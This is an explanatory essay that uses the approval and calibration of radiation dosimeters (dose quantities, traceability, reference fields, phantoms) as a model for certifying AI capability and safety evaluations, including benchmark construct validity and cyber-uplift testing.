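# Approving and calibrating personal dosimeters as a model for certifying AI capability and safety evaluations

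## What makes a measurement legal, and how a dosimeter compares with an AI evaluation

A personal dosimeter is a small device, usually a badge worn on the chest, that records how much ionising radiation its wearer receives. Ionising radiation (commonly X-rays, gamma rays, beta particles or neutrons) carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which can damage living tissue. Radiographers, nuclear plant workers and cardiologists who operate under X-ray guidance wear dosimeters because nobody can see or feel radiation at ordinary workplace levels, and the main harm, cancer, may take decades to appear.

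A personal dosimeter's reading has a legal standing that most measurements lack. The German Commission on Radiological Protection's *Personal Dosimeter Requirements* (2011) lists official evidence that doses have stayed within the limits as one of the purposes of monitoring. A device that can supply such evidence is a legal measuring instrument, meaning that the law accepts its readings for a stated purpose because it has passed prescribed tests and been approved. Shop scales and petrol pumps are more familiar examples.

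Tests of AI systems have begun to carry some of the same weight. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. The European Union's AI Act also refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in several provisions. Before anyone may rely on a dosimeter's readings in law, its maker has to show how large their errors can be. A comparable procedure for AI evaluations is still mostly an idea, and dosimetry is one possible model for it.

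### Dose and its limits

The absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. Some kinds of radiation do more harm per joule than others, and some organs are more sensitive, so protection law uses the effective dose, which is the absorbed dose weighted by radiation type and organ and summed over the whole body. Its unit is the sievert, but workers' doses are small enough that they are usually given in millisieverts (mSv). A chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem (Fortune, 2026), or 0.1 mSv.

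A dose limit is the dose that an individual may not exceed in a stated period. The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2014) sets it at 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public. In special circumstances, national authorities may allow a worker up to 50 mSv in one year, provided the average over any five consecutive years does not exceed 20 mSv a year. The American limit for workers is 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, according to *Occupational Dose Limits* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations. Both systems have separate limits for the lens of the eye and the skin, and both add up a worker's exposure across jobs. An American employer must subtract from the annual limit any dose the worker has already received that year while working for someone else.

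A worker with a recorded dose of 30 mSv for the year is over the ordinary European limit but well within the American one. The physics is the same in both places, but the limits reflect different decisions about acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has explained that in 1991 it chose a limit at which a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. To convert that risk into a dose limit, the agency had to assume how harm depends on dose. It assumed that the probability of cancer rises in a straight line with dose, with no threshold below which the risk is zero.

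That straight-line assumption is now under review. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop a rule based on it, which requires employers to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" below the limits. Announcing the proposal, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, stressed that the limits themselves "remain unchanged". The numbers would stay the same, but the draft would also let workers exceed certain annual limits under a planned extension if their doses stay below a multiyear cap.

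In the United States, radiation workers must be individually monitored only if their expected dose reaches 0.5 rem (5 mSv) a year, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

### How a badge turns radiation into a number

A badge measures the personal dose equivalent Hp(10), which is the dose at 10 mm depth in the body below the point where the worker wears the badge. Hp(10) stands in for effective dose, which no badge can measure because it depends on what every organ absorbs. The badge measures even Hp(10) indirectly, through a physical trace that radiation leaves in its detector.

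In a thermoluminescent dosimeter, the detector is a small crystal, often of lithium fluoride. Radiation frees electrons inside it, and some of them fall into defects called traps, where they can stay for months. The worker sends the badge back to a laboratory, which heats the crystal to a few hundred degrees. The heat releases the trapped electrons, which give off light as they drop to a lower energy, and a detector measures the total light. A larger dose traps more electrons and so produces more light. Heating also empties the traps, so the laboratory can reuse the crystal but in practice can read each dose only once.

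An optically stimulated luminescence dosimeter, typically made of aluminium oxide or beryllium oxide, stores the dose in the same way, but the laboratory releases the electrons with light instead of heat. A brief flash empties only a small share of the traps, so the laboratory can read the dosimeter again if somebody disputes the first reading.

Film is the oldest of the passive types. Radiation alters grains of silver bromide in the emulsion, the developer turns those grains into black silver, and an instrument measures how dark the film is. A dose of low-energy X-rays darkens film much more than the same dose of gamma rays. The badge holder therefore has small metal and plastic filters over parts of the film, and the laboratory estimates the energy of the radiation from the pattern of darkening behind them.

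Electronic dosimeters measure dose as it arrives. Most contain a silicon diode with a small voltage across it. When radiation interacts with the silicon, it frees a little charge, a circuit registers a pulse, and a processor converts the pulse count into dose. The wearer can read the dose at any time, and the device can sound an alarm. A passive badge gives no reading until the laboratory processes it, usually after one to three months of wear.

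A worker's recorded dose depends on more than the badge, as an invented example shows. A laboratory gives a crystal a known dose of 2 mSv, and its reader registers 40,000 counts of light, so each count stands for 0.05 microsieverts. After a month, a worker's badge gives 9,200 counts. Natural background radiation contributes about 0.06 mSv a month, according to the German Commission on Radiological Protection, which is equivalent to 1,200 counts. The laboratory subtracts these and records the other 8,000 counts as a dose of 0.4 mSv. An error in the crystal, the reader, the conversion factor or the subtraction would also have affected the recorded dose. For this reason, the Commission uses "personal dosimeter" broadly, so that it can mean the part worn on the body, the device that evaluates it, or the whole system.

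### From a reading to a legal measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has its own words for the things that have to be right before the 0.4 mSv can count.

The first is the measurand, the quantity to be measured, defined precisely enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. For a whole-body badge it is Hp(10). For a ring dosimeter on a surgeon's finger it is the dose 0.07 mm below the surface of the skin. Even a good chest badge cannot measure that dose, because the surgeon's hands may be in the beam while the chest is well outside it.

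Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with known values of the quantity it measures. The 2 mSv exposure in the example was a calibration, done in a reference field, which is a radiation field of known type, energy and strength. In machine learning, "calibrated" has another meaning. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense even if nobody had ever calibrated the test that measures it against known values.

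The known value comes from a chain of earlier measurements. For example, the laboratory might have measured the output of its radioactive source with a reference instrument calibrated by a better-equipped laboratory, which had compared its own standard with the one at a national institute such as Germany's Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt. The reading is traceable if this chain has no gaps and every link has a stated uncertainty.

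A reading also depends on conditions other than the quantity being measured. Metrologists call these influence quantities. Photon energy is the classic example for dosimeters, as the film badge shows. Others include the angle at which the radiation arrives, temperature and humidity. The German Commission wants a whole-body dosimeter to stay within its error limits for radiation arriving up to 60 degrees from straight ahead and for air temperatures from −10 to 40 °C.

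Checking all of this on every badge would be too expensive, and some of the checks (shock, vibration) might ruin the badge. A testing institute therefore runs a type test, which puts samples of one design through the full set of doses, energies, angles and climates. The result covers every instrument of that design, but the test cannot catch a cracked diode in one unit. Verification is a much shorter check that a single electronic dosimeter reads correctly at one or two known doses, so it will not reveal that the whole design reads low for soft X-rays.

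Accreditation formally recognises that a laboratory is competent to do stated tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an accreditation programme called NVLAP, and NIST's *Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry LAP* (2013) sets out the requirements for dosimetry processors. Assessors visit the site, and the processor must take part satisfactorily in proficiency tests for each dosimeter type and radiation category it wants accredited. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory provides these tests. The programme is formally voluntary, but US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require licensees to use an accredited processor.

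To have legal standing, a measurement must be accurate and somebody must be answerable for it. A public authority grants legal approval, through a process that varies by country. Under Germany's 2011 arrangements, the federal environment ministry, acting with committees of the states, had to approve a dosimeter before it could be used for official dosimetry. An appointed monitoring service then had to read the dosimeter or collate its results. German plants also used "operational" dosimeters, which their own radiation protection staff handed out and evaluated. These could be as accurate as official dosimeters, and their readings helped to manage the work, but the readings did not become the official dose because the appointed service had no part in them.

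### The parts of an AI evaluation

An evaluation suite gives an AI model tasks and turns the model's behaviour into a result. Carro and colleagues examined the design of many published evaluations and drew up a scheme of their elements. It includes most of what is described below, sometimes under different names.

The tasks may be closed-ended, where the model picks from a set of options, or open-ended, where it has to produce something new. Tasks for AI agents can take many steps, and the agent might have to plan, use tools and correct its own work before there is anything to score.

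A layer of software, often called a harness or scaffold, connects the tasks to the model. It wraps each task in a prompt template, passes it to the model, carries out any commands the model issues, and stops the run when it reaches a limit on time or text. It also fixes the sampling settings, such as temperature. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software draws one at random, with temperature controlling how often it draws an unlikely one. Because of this randomness, the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

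A scorer then judges the output. The scorer may be an answer key, a program that checks whether code works, a person, or a second AI model. Carro and colleagues advise against using an AI scorer from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to prefer their own output. They also note that the order in which an AI scorer sees two answers can bias its verdict.

The last part of the suite is the aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one result and can affect that result more than any other part. Suppose that a suite runs each task five times, and that a model has an independent 20% chance of success on every attempt. Its expected average success rate is 20%. If the rule instead counts a task as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the expected score for the same answers is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

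The laboratory that runs the evaluation suite may be the developer's own team, a government institute or a private firm. It installs the suite, chooses any options the suite leaves open, and decides which crashed runs to repeat. It also has to identify exactly what it tested. Carro and colleagues ask for the model's name and version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant, and the settings and tools it had.

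They also warn against confusing the criterion (what a good answer would show) with the metric (the formula that stands in for it). In metrological terms, "67% of tasks solved" is a reading, and whether it measures, say, the ability to break into computer networks depends on what the measurand was and whether anyone had defined it.

### Lining up the two

The table pairs the parts of dosimetry with those of AI evaluation. A capability threshold (last row) is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or holds back a release.

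| In dosimetry | In AI evaluation | Where the match may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The radiation being measured | The model under test | Radiation does not react to a badge; a model may react to a test |
| The dosimeter, with its reader | The evaluation suite, with its software | A badge only has to be present; a suite has to draw the behaviour out |
| The dosimetry service | The laboratory that runs the suite | The laboratory may belong to the model's developer |
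| Hp(10) | The capability or safety property in question | Two laboratories may not mean the same thing by it |
| Photon energy, angle, temperature | Prompt wording, sampling settings, tools, budget | Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that matter |
| The reference field | A reference model, with a known or agreed level of the property | No physical standard fixes the level |
| The dose limit | The capability threshold | The relation between score and harm is much less clear |

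Some rows of this comparison may well fail when tested. The pairing of evaluation suite with dosimeter seems fairly sound. Both are systems of several parts that produce one number, and in both the worst error is a reading that is too low, because it leaves a worker exposed to radiation or a dangerous model without safeguards.

The people who write an evaluation suite decide whether the model's temperature setting is an influence quantity. If their specification fixes the setting at one value, that value is part of the instrument, like the thickness of a filter in a film badge. If the laboratory can choose the setting, it is an influence quantity, and someone has to measure how much it changes the result.

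The comparison is weakest at the reference field. A laboratory can deliver 2 mSv to a badge and know the dose to within a few per cent, because a chain of physical measurements links the source's output to a national standard. No such source exists for hacking skill or honesty. A laboratory can pick a model and declare its level of either, but so far it can base that mostly on other tests, which also lack a comparable standard.

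## Defining the quantity to be measured

Nobody can build a reference model for hacking skill until someone defines hacking skill. Dosimetry started with the same problem, because the law states its main dose limits in a quantity nobody can measure.

### Effective dose and its stand-in

The European limit of 20 mSv a year applies to effective dose, which has this formula:

E = Σ_T w_T × (Σ_R w_R × D_T,R)

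D_T,R is the average energy per kilogram that radiation of type R deposits in organ T. The factor w_R adjusts for how harmful the radiation is (1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 20 for alpha particles), and w_T is the organ's share of the total harm when the whole body receives a uniform dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) chooses both weights, and its current values of w_T include 0.12 for the lungs, 0.04 for the thyroid and 0.01 for the skin. If X-rays deliver 10 milligrays (thousandths of a joule per kilogram) to the thyroid and nothing elsewhere, the effective dose is 0.4 mSv. The same dose to the lungs alone would give 1.2 mSv.

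Even detectors inside every organ of a living worker could not measure effective dose (E) exactly, because the ICRP defines organ doses for standard model bodies, not for individuals. The International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU) therefore maintains a second set of quantities that instruments can measure. ICRU Report 95 (2020) calls these operational quantities. It calls effective dose and related quantities protection quantities, which are "by their nature, not measurable".

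The operational quantity for whole-body badges is Hp(10). It is the absorbed dose in soft tissue at one depth below one point on the body, multiplied by a factor for the type of radiation, which is 1 for photons (X-rays and gamma rays). The definition does not involve organs or organ weights.

*Response of photon dosimeters and survey instruments to new operational quantities* (Otto, 2019) describes operational quantities as conservative estimates of the protection quantities, meaning that they should err on the high side. When a worker faces the source with a badge on the chest, the dose at 10 mm is usually at least as high as the weighted average over the organs, because radiation weakens as it passes through the body and most of the sensitive organs lie deeper than 10 mm.

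According to the ICRU, Hp(10) gives acceptable estimates of effective dose for photons only at energies between 70 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and 3,000 keV, a range that includes the gamma rays from caesium-137 and cobalt-60. Below 70 keV, it overestimates effective dose. Bossin, Carbonez and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of the ICRU 95 quantities for various personal dosimetry techniques*, explain that such photons still contribute to the dose at 10 mm but add little to the average over the whole body. Above 3,000 keV, it underestimates effective dose, because the electrons that these photons set in motion carry much of the energy deeper into the body. A chest badge can also read low when the source is behind the worker, because the worker's body shields the badge.

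### Replacing the stand-in

In Report 95 the ICRU proposes to replace Hp(10) with a quantity called personal dose, written Hp. It is the fluence Φ (the number of particles crossing a unit of area) multiplied by a coefficient h:

Hp = h × Φ, where h = E / Φ

Physicists obtain the coefficient by simulating radiation in model bodies. Otto (2021), in *ICRU Report 95*, notes that the same bodies are used for the protection quantities. For a given energy and direction, Hp therefore equals effective dose by construction. The definition no longer includes the depth of 10 mm.

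The size of the change depends on the workplace. Otto (2023), in *ICRU Report 95 and Environmental Measurements*, puts Hp at 0.86 times Hp(10) for the photon energies typical of radioactive isotopes, but 0.2 times Hp(10) for low-energy X-rays that scatter back from a patient. If a nuclear plant worker and a cardiologist each have 10 mSv on record for the year, the same exposures under the new definition would give the plant worker 8.6 mSv and the cardiologist 2 mSv, assuming the cardiologist's whole dose came from such scatter.

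Today's badges would not show those 2 mSv. Bossin and colleagues used existing test data to recalculate the response (the reading divided by the true value) for the new quantity in five dosimetry systems used in Switzerland, which rely on four detection techniques. They needed no new irradiation, because the new response is the old one multiplied by the ratio of the old coefficient to the new. All five systems had met the international limits for Hp(10), but below 70 keV they all overestimated Hp, most by a factor of about four.

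Badges with four or five detector elements behind different filters may need only new software, because an algorithm can infer the photon energy from the pattern of signals and correct for it. Simpler badges might need a physical redesign. The correction could also be inaccurate when radiation arrives at a steep angle or includes beta particles. Bossin and colleagues think it is still unclear whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and the ICRU advises a gradual transition.

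So the same badge can pass every test under one definition and be wrong by a factor of four under another. Physicists could work out that factor because they can calculate effective dose, even though they cannot measure it. AI evaluators have no equivalent calculation, and several of the difficulties described below stem from this.

### From a legal phrase to a score

A statute might forbid the release of any AI model that gives "substantial uplift to a cyberattack". The concern behind this invented phrase is that access to the model will lead to more successful attacks, or worse ones, but no laboratory can observe that effect before release.

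The next step is to turn the concern into a construct, a property precise enough to reason about. "Uplift" implies a comparison, so the construct could be an attacker's probability of success with the model minus the same attacker's probability without it. This still doesn't define "substantial". If the model raises a novice's chance from 1% to 4%, the chance quadruples but grows by only 3 percentage points. If it raises a professional's chance from 40% to 60%, the increase is larger in points (20) but smaller as a ratio (1.5 times). The statute would ban different models depending on which measure its drafters had in mind.

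Someone then has to choose tasks. The most direct method would be a controlled trial in which people attack a test network with and without the model's help. Such trials are slow and expensive, so an evaluator may instead let the model attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, on its own. The hardest cyber range at the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI can mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed every test in that range. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed all of them.

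This is strong evidence of what the newer model can do by itself, but weaker evidence about uplift, which also depends on what the attacker could already do. A model that gets stuck at the sixth of ten steps fails the test, but it may still greatly help a criminal who can do that step unaided. A model that completes all ten steps adds little for attackers who already have an equally good one.

Finally, a scoring rule reduces the runs to a number, such as the share of networks that the model took over. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, describe this structure as a proxy of a proxy. Test scenarios stand in for the construct, and outputs and numbers stand in for behaviour in those scenarios. Hp(10) is also a proxy, but it stands in for effective dose directly, and physicists know how much the two differ at each energy.

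### What two laboratories would have to agree on

A usable definition for the imaginary statute would be much longer than the original phrase. It might define the quantity as the number of percentage points by which access to the released version of the model raises the share of people who gain control of a specified test network within 40 hours. The participants would have two years' experience of IT support, no security training, and a standard set of tools, and they would be compared with similar people who have only the tools. Each part of this definition is a choice that someone else could reasonably make differently.

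| What the definition has to fix | One defensible choice | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The released model, with its safeguards | The same model after someone has trained its refusals away |
| Tools | A chat window | A command line, attack software and internet access |
| Effort | One attempt on a small budget | Many attempts, of which the best counts |
| User's skill | A novice | A professional attacker |
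| Comparison | People with a search engine | People with last year's best freely available model |
| Attack | A known flaw in one machine | Control of a defended company network |

Two laboratories that differ on any row are measuring different things, even if both call the result "cyber uplift". A difference in the tools row alone can change the outcome. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the foundation running a benchmark of abstract puzzles recorded 62.7% for the model with the foundation's standard connecting software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. Neither figure is an error, but with a legal threshold of 80%, the model would have been above or below the line depending on which software the laboratory used.

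Small differences in prompting can also affect benchmark results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier benchmarking project, on 14 tests that were nominally the same. On ten of these, the two projects' rankings of the models agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts contained worked examples and theirs did not, which affected how the models formatted their answers. The comparison covered just three models, so the figures are rough.

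Yu and colleagues want evaluators to record the date and point of access to the model, a checksum of its weights (a short code that changes if the weights do), the exact system prompt, and the version of any AI scorer. This record lets a second laboratory repeat the test, but it does not help answer the harder question of whether the test measures what its name suggests.

### How well existing benchmarks measure what they name

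Psychologists call this construct validity. They needed the idea for tests of traits such as personality, where nobody can check the result directly. For an AI benchmark, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable benchmarks. Most of these papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the papers offered a definition that the field broadly accepts. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10%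 used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Safety benchmarks look no better. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 38% grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard, while 68% relied on isolated, single-turn interactions (one prompt and one answer). A cyberattack takes many steps, so such a test could hardly measure how much a model helps someone carry one out. The review also found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates, which give a trivial failure the same weight as a serious one. The reviewers advise treating their counts as trends rather than exact measurements.

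Both reviews deal mainly with how researchers designed and documented their benchmarks. Desai and colleagues instead looked at whether benchmarks agree with each other. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to formatting. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as refusal or bias, often did not, and some correlations were near zero or negative. Among capability benchmarks, knowledge and reasoning tests agreed about as well across the two categories as within them, so the two labels may not refer to different abilities.

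They also tested whether benchmarks agree because they share a concept or because they share a scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by an AI scorer. Sharing either one increased agreement, but in a joint analysis the effect of format was about twice as large. By contrast, the five Swiss dosimetry systems use different materials and detection techniques, yet all five measured Hp(10) within the same limits.

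BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how a benchmark can measure something other than what it was designed to measure. In one of its questions, a woman and a man often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no basis for choosing. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

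Desai and colleagues rightly warn that weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several genuine dimensions. Dosimetry has separate quantities for the whole body and the skin because no single number could cover both. If "refusal" covers several properties, a certifier would likewise have to define each one and set a separate limit for it.

### Benchmark scores and real work

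Even benchmarks that agree with one another may predict little about performance outside the laboratory. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, and has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) grade the output against the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

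Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the index. The tasks all came from one employer, so house style may explain part of the shortfall, but a top index score still did not guarantee acceptable work.

One likely reason is that benchmarks have to be cheap and quick to run. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this limits them to clean tasks with definite endings, whereas real work is messy. Another likely reason is that a single index averages different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Effective dose also combines different quantities,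 but its weights represent harm. A general capability index isn't weighted by harm, so a model could become more dangerous in one field without changing the total much.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. Hong and colleagues note that a manager would have rejected or revised every October output if a person had submitted it, so the 65% would have been zero under a pass/fail rule. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on paid freelance projects, uses such a rule. It counts only projects where human judges find the work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Fable 5, the highest at the time. Pass/fail seems right for a model acting alone, since half an attack achieves little, but partial credit is probably more accurate for uplift, because the attacker can do the rest.

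### A record and a prediction

The two kinds of measurement also differ in a more basic way that better tasks would not change. When a laboratory reads 0.4 mSv from a badge, it records a dose that one worker has already received, and nothing the worker does next year can make that reading wrong. People use a capability result to judge what may happen later, with other users, other tools and far more attempts than the laboratory made.

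A success in a capability evaluation shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the laboratory stopped too soon. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of completing a certain attack on each independent attempt, and that the laboratory makes 50 attempts. The probability that all 50 fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If they do, the laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 6%. If attackers later make 10,000 attempts at the true rate of 1%, they can expect about 100 successes.

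Radiation protection also involves predicting how much a given dose raises the risk of cancer. That prediction helps justify the dose limit but doesn't affect the dosimeter's reading, so the NRC can reconsider its assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose without anyone having to recalibrate a badge.

AI certification could copy this division of labour. The measurand would then be the share of specified tasks that a specified model completed under specified conditions. The regulator would make the prediction when setting the capability threshold, and would have to defend that threshold separately.

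Yu and colleagues give a simple example of the reasoning that would then be needed. On one safety test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hate requests, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate. They multiply each failure rate by the share of such requests in a large collection of real conversations (0.05% for self-harm and 0.14% for hate), which gives roughly 11 and 69 failures per million queries, a sixfold difference. The method assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which may not be true. It would be of little use for serious cyberattacks, since a sample of everyday conversations provides almost no evidence of how often a capable criminal will attempt one.

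### Whether useful and conservative is enough

A defender of AI certification could say that this standard is too strict. Hp(10) overstates effective dose severalfold for some X-rays, yet radiation protection has relied on quantities of this kind since the 1980s. The ICRP judged in Publication 116 that the operational quantities were still good approximations of effective dose over the energy ranges it had considered in the 1990s. On this view, an AI measure only has to be useful and err on the safe side, even if it does not capture the true danger of a model.

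I think this is a good answer to anyone who wants to put off certification until researchers agree on what reasoning or honesty is.

Legislators can specify a stand-in quantity, as they did with Hp(10). Evaluators can deliberately raise a capability reading by allowing the highest effort and the best tools, switching off safeguards and crediting partial progress. Yu and colleagues suggest going further by using safety margins, as engineers do, and treating the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use.

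Nobody can yet show that the result errs on the safe side. Physicists can calculate effective dose for the same radiation, so they know where Hp(10) is wrong, in which direction and by how much. These calculations also showed that Hp(10) is not conservative at high energies. There is no corresponding calculation for a cyber range, so a safety margin of two or ten would be a guess. More effort and better tools raise the reading, but it may still be lower than what a determined attacker could achieve.

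Overstatement also causes problems. A cardiologist whose dose is overstated may have to stop operating earlier in the year than the actual dose warrants. If a suite were so conservative that every current model exceeded the threshold, a regulator could not use it to tell the models apart.

Controlled trials with human attackers could supply part of the missing evidence. By running them on a few models, evaluators could check whether suite scores rise with measured uplift and whether any low-scoring model still helped attackers a great deal. The results would hold only for the kinds of attacker and network in the trial, much as Hp(10) is a good estimate only within a range of energies. Without such trials, a certifier could defensibly certify that a model completed a given number of tests in a named cyber range with named tools, but not that it gives no substantial uplift.

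## Calibrating a dosimeter in a known radiation field

To calibrate a badge for Hp(10), the quantity set by law, a laboratory must expose it to a known amount. National institutes start from a simpler quantity called air kerma. Photons passing through air knock electrons out of its atoms, and air kerma is the initial kinetic energy of those electrons per kilogram of air, measured in grays. Unlike Hp(10), air kerma is not defined at a depth in the body, so physicists can measure it with an instrument alone in the beam. A laboratory further down the calibration chain then multiplies the air kerma by a calculated coefficient to get Hp(10).

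### From the primary standard to the calibration laboratory

A primary standard is the instrument at the top of the calibration chain. There is no better dosimeter to calibrate it against, so its value comes from basic physical measurements. Maringer and Steurer, in *International co-operation, basic principles and on-going developments in radiation protection metrology*, describe Austria's primary standards, which for X-rays are free-air chambers. The beam enters a chamber through a hole of known area and crosses the air between two parallel plates. The electrons it frees lose their energy by knocking out more electrons, and a voltage across the plates collects the charge. Dividing this charge by the mass of air in which the beam released it, multiplying by the energy needed to release one coulomb in dry air (about 34 joules), and making some small corrections gives the air kerma.

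Gamma rays from caesium-137 release electrons fast enough to travel a metre or more in air, so a free-air chamber for measuring these rays would be impractically large. The Austrian institute instead uses a small air cavity inside a graphite wall and calculates how the wall affects the result.

Maringer and Steurer give the uncertainty of the Austrian standards as 0.8% to 2.0%. This is an expanded uncertainty, meaning the true value should lie within that distance of the stated value about 95% of the time. All uncertainty percentages below are also expanded uncertainties.

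The only way to check a primary standard is to compare it with other primary standards. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) has its own primary standards and organises regular comparisons. These can reveal that one institute has measured the volume of its cavity wrongly, but they would not reveal an error in the figure of 34 joules, because every institute uses that figure.

Only some countries have a primary standard for radiation dose. The others rely on secondary standards dosimetry laboratories, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization have linked in a network since 1976. According to the IAEA's *Establishing a Secondary Standards Dosimetry Laboratory*, many of these laboratories trace their measurements through the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, while others send their reference instruments to a primary laboratory.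 A laboratory can also trace different measurements to different primary standards. The Seibersdorf laboratory traces its caesium-137 measurements to the BIPM and its X-ray measurements to the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt in Germany.

A primary standard stays in its laboratory, so a sturdier instrument, the transfer chamber, is used to carry its value elsewhere. The IAEA's *Technical protocol of the radiation protection comparison* (2025) describes one, a hollow plastic sphere holding about 800 cm³ of air, that the agency ships to laboratories to check their calibrations. The sphere produces 26 microcoulombs of charge per gray, so in the IAEA's caesium-137 beam, which delivers about 78 micrograys a minute at 2.5 m, its current is only 34 trillionths of an ampere. Because the current is so small, the receiving laboratory first has to check its cables for leakage current. The IAEA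 calibrates the sphere before shipping it and again after it returns, and trusts the comparison only if the two results differ by less than 0.5%.

Even a perfect chamber needs correcting for air temperature and pressure. Warm or low-pressure air has fewer atoms per cubic centimetre, so the same radiation releases less charge in it. At 25 °C and 98 kilopascals, a chamber calibrated for 20 °C and 101.325 kilopascals would read about 5% low without the correction.

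### Making the reference field

Besides a chamber it can trust, the calibration laboratory needs a radiation beam. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) specifies suitable beams in its standard ISO 4037. The simplest come from radioactive sources such as caesium-137, which emits gamma rays of 662 keV, and cobalt-60, which emits gamma rays of 1,173 and 1,333 keV. The source sits in heavy shielding, and the laboratory opens a shutter for a set time.

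For lower energies the laboratory uses an X-ray tube, which produces photons of every energy up to a maximum set by its voltage. That range is too broad to measure a badge's response at one energy, so metal filters absorb most of the weaker photons and leave a narrow band. ISO calls these beams the N series (for "narrow"), and the number after the N is the tube voltage in kilovolts. Xu and Zhao (2021), in *Calibration and Measurement of the X-Ray Personal Dose Equivalent*, made N-60 with 4 mm of aluminium and 0.6 mm of copper, which gave a mean energy of about 48 keV. For N-100 they used the same aluminium and about 5 mm of copper, which raised the mean to 83 keV.

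A laboratory checks such a beam by measuring its half-value layer, the thickness of metal that halves the air kerma. More energetic photons get through more metal. ISO's value for N-100 is 1.09 mm of copper, and Xu and Zhao measured 1.13 mm, which they judged close enough.

A beam that passes the checks is a "matched" field, and the laboratory may use ISO's published coefficients for it. If a beam doesn't match, the laboratory can measure its energy spectrum and calculate its own coefficient, or measure Hp(10) directly with a special ionisation chamber built into a plastic slab. Even for matched fields, ISO (2021) recommends its coefficients only at stated distances from the source, such as 1.0 m and 2.5 m.

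### The slab and the coefficient

Hp(10) is a dose inside a body, so it doesn't exist in an empty beam. The body also scatters some of the radiation back to the badge. Laboratories therefore fix the badge to a phantom, an object that scatters radiation roughly as a body does. For badges worn on the trunk, ISO's *Reference radiation fields for radiation protection* (2012) prescribes a water-filled plastic box measuring 30 by 30 by 15 cm. Finger dosimeters go on a plastic rod 19 mm in diameter.

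The conversion coefficient is the ratio of Hp(10) to air kerma:

h = Hp(10) / K

where K is the air kerma measured at the same point without the phantom. For caesium-137 and a badge that faces the source, h is about 1.21 sieverts per gray. It exceeds 1 mainly because tissue absorbs about a tenth more energy per kilogram than air does, and because of the radiation scattered inside the body. It changes with photon energy and with the angle of the beam.

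The air kerma in the beam and the signal that the badge produces are physical facts, but committees chose the depth of 10 mm and the material of the imaginary body for which physicists calculate h. That material, ICRU tissue, is defined as 76.2% oxygen, 11.1% carbon, 10.1% hydrogen and 2.6% nitrogen by mass. It isn't available as a standard material, so the real phantom contains water. Water scatters radiation slightly differently, but ISO tells laboratories not to correct for the difference.

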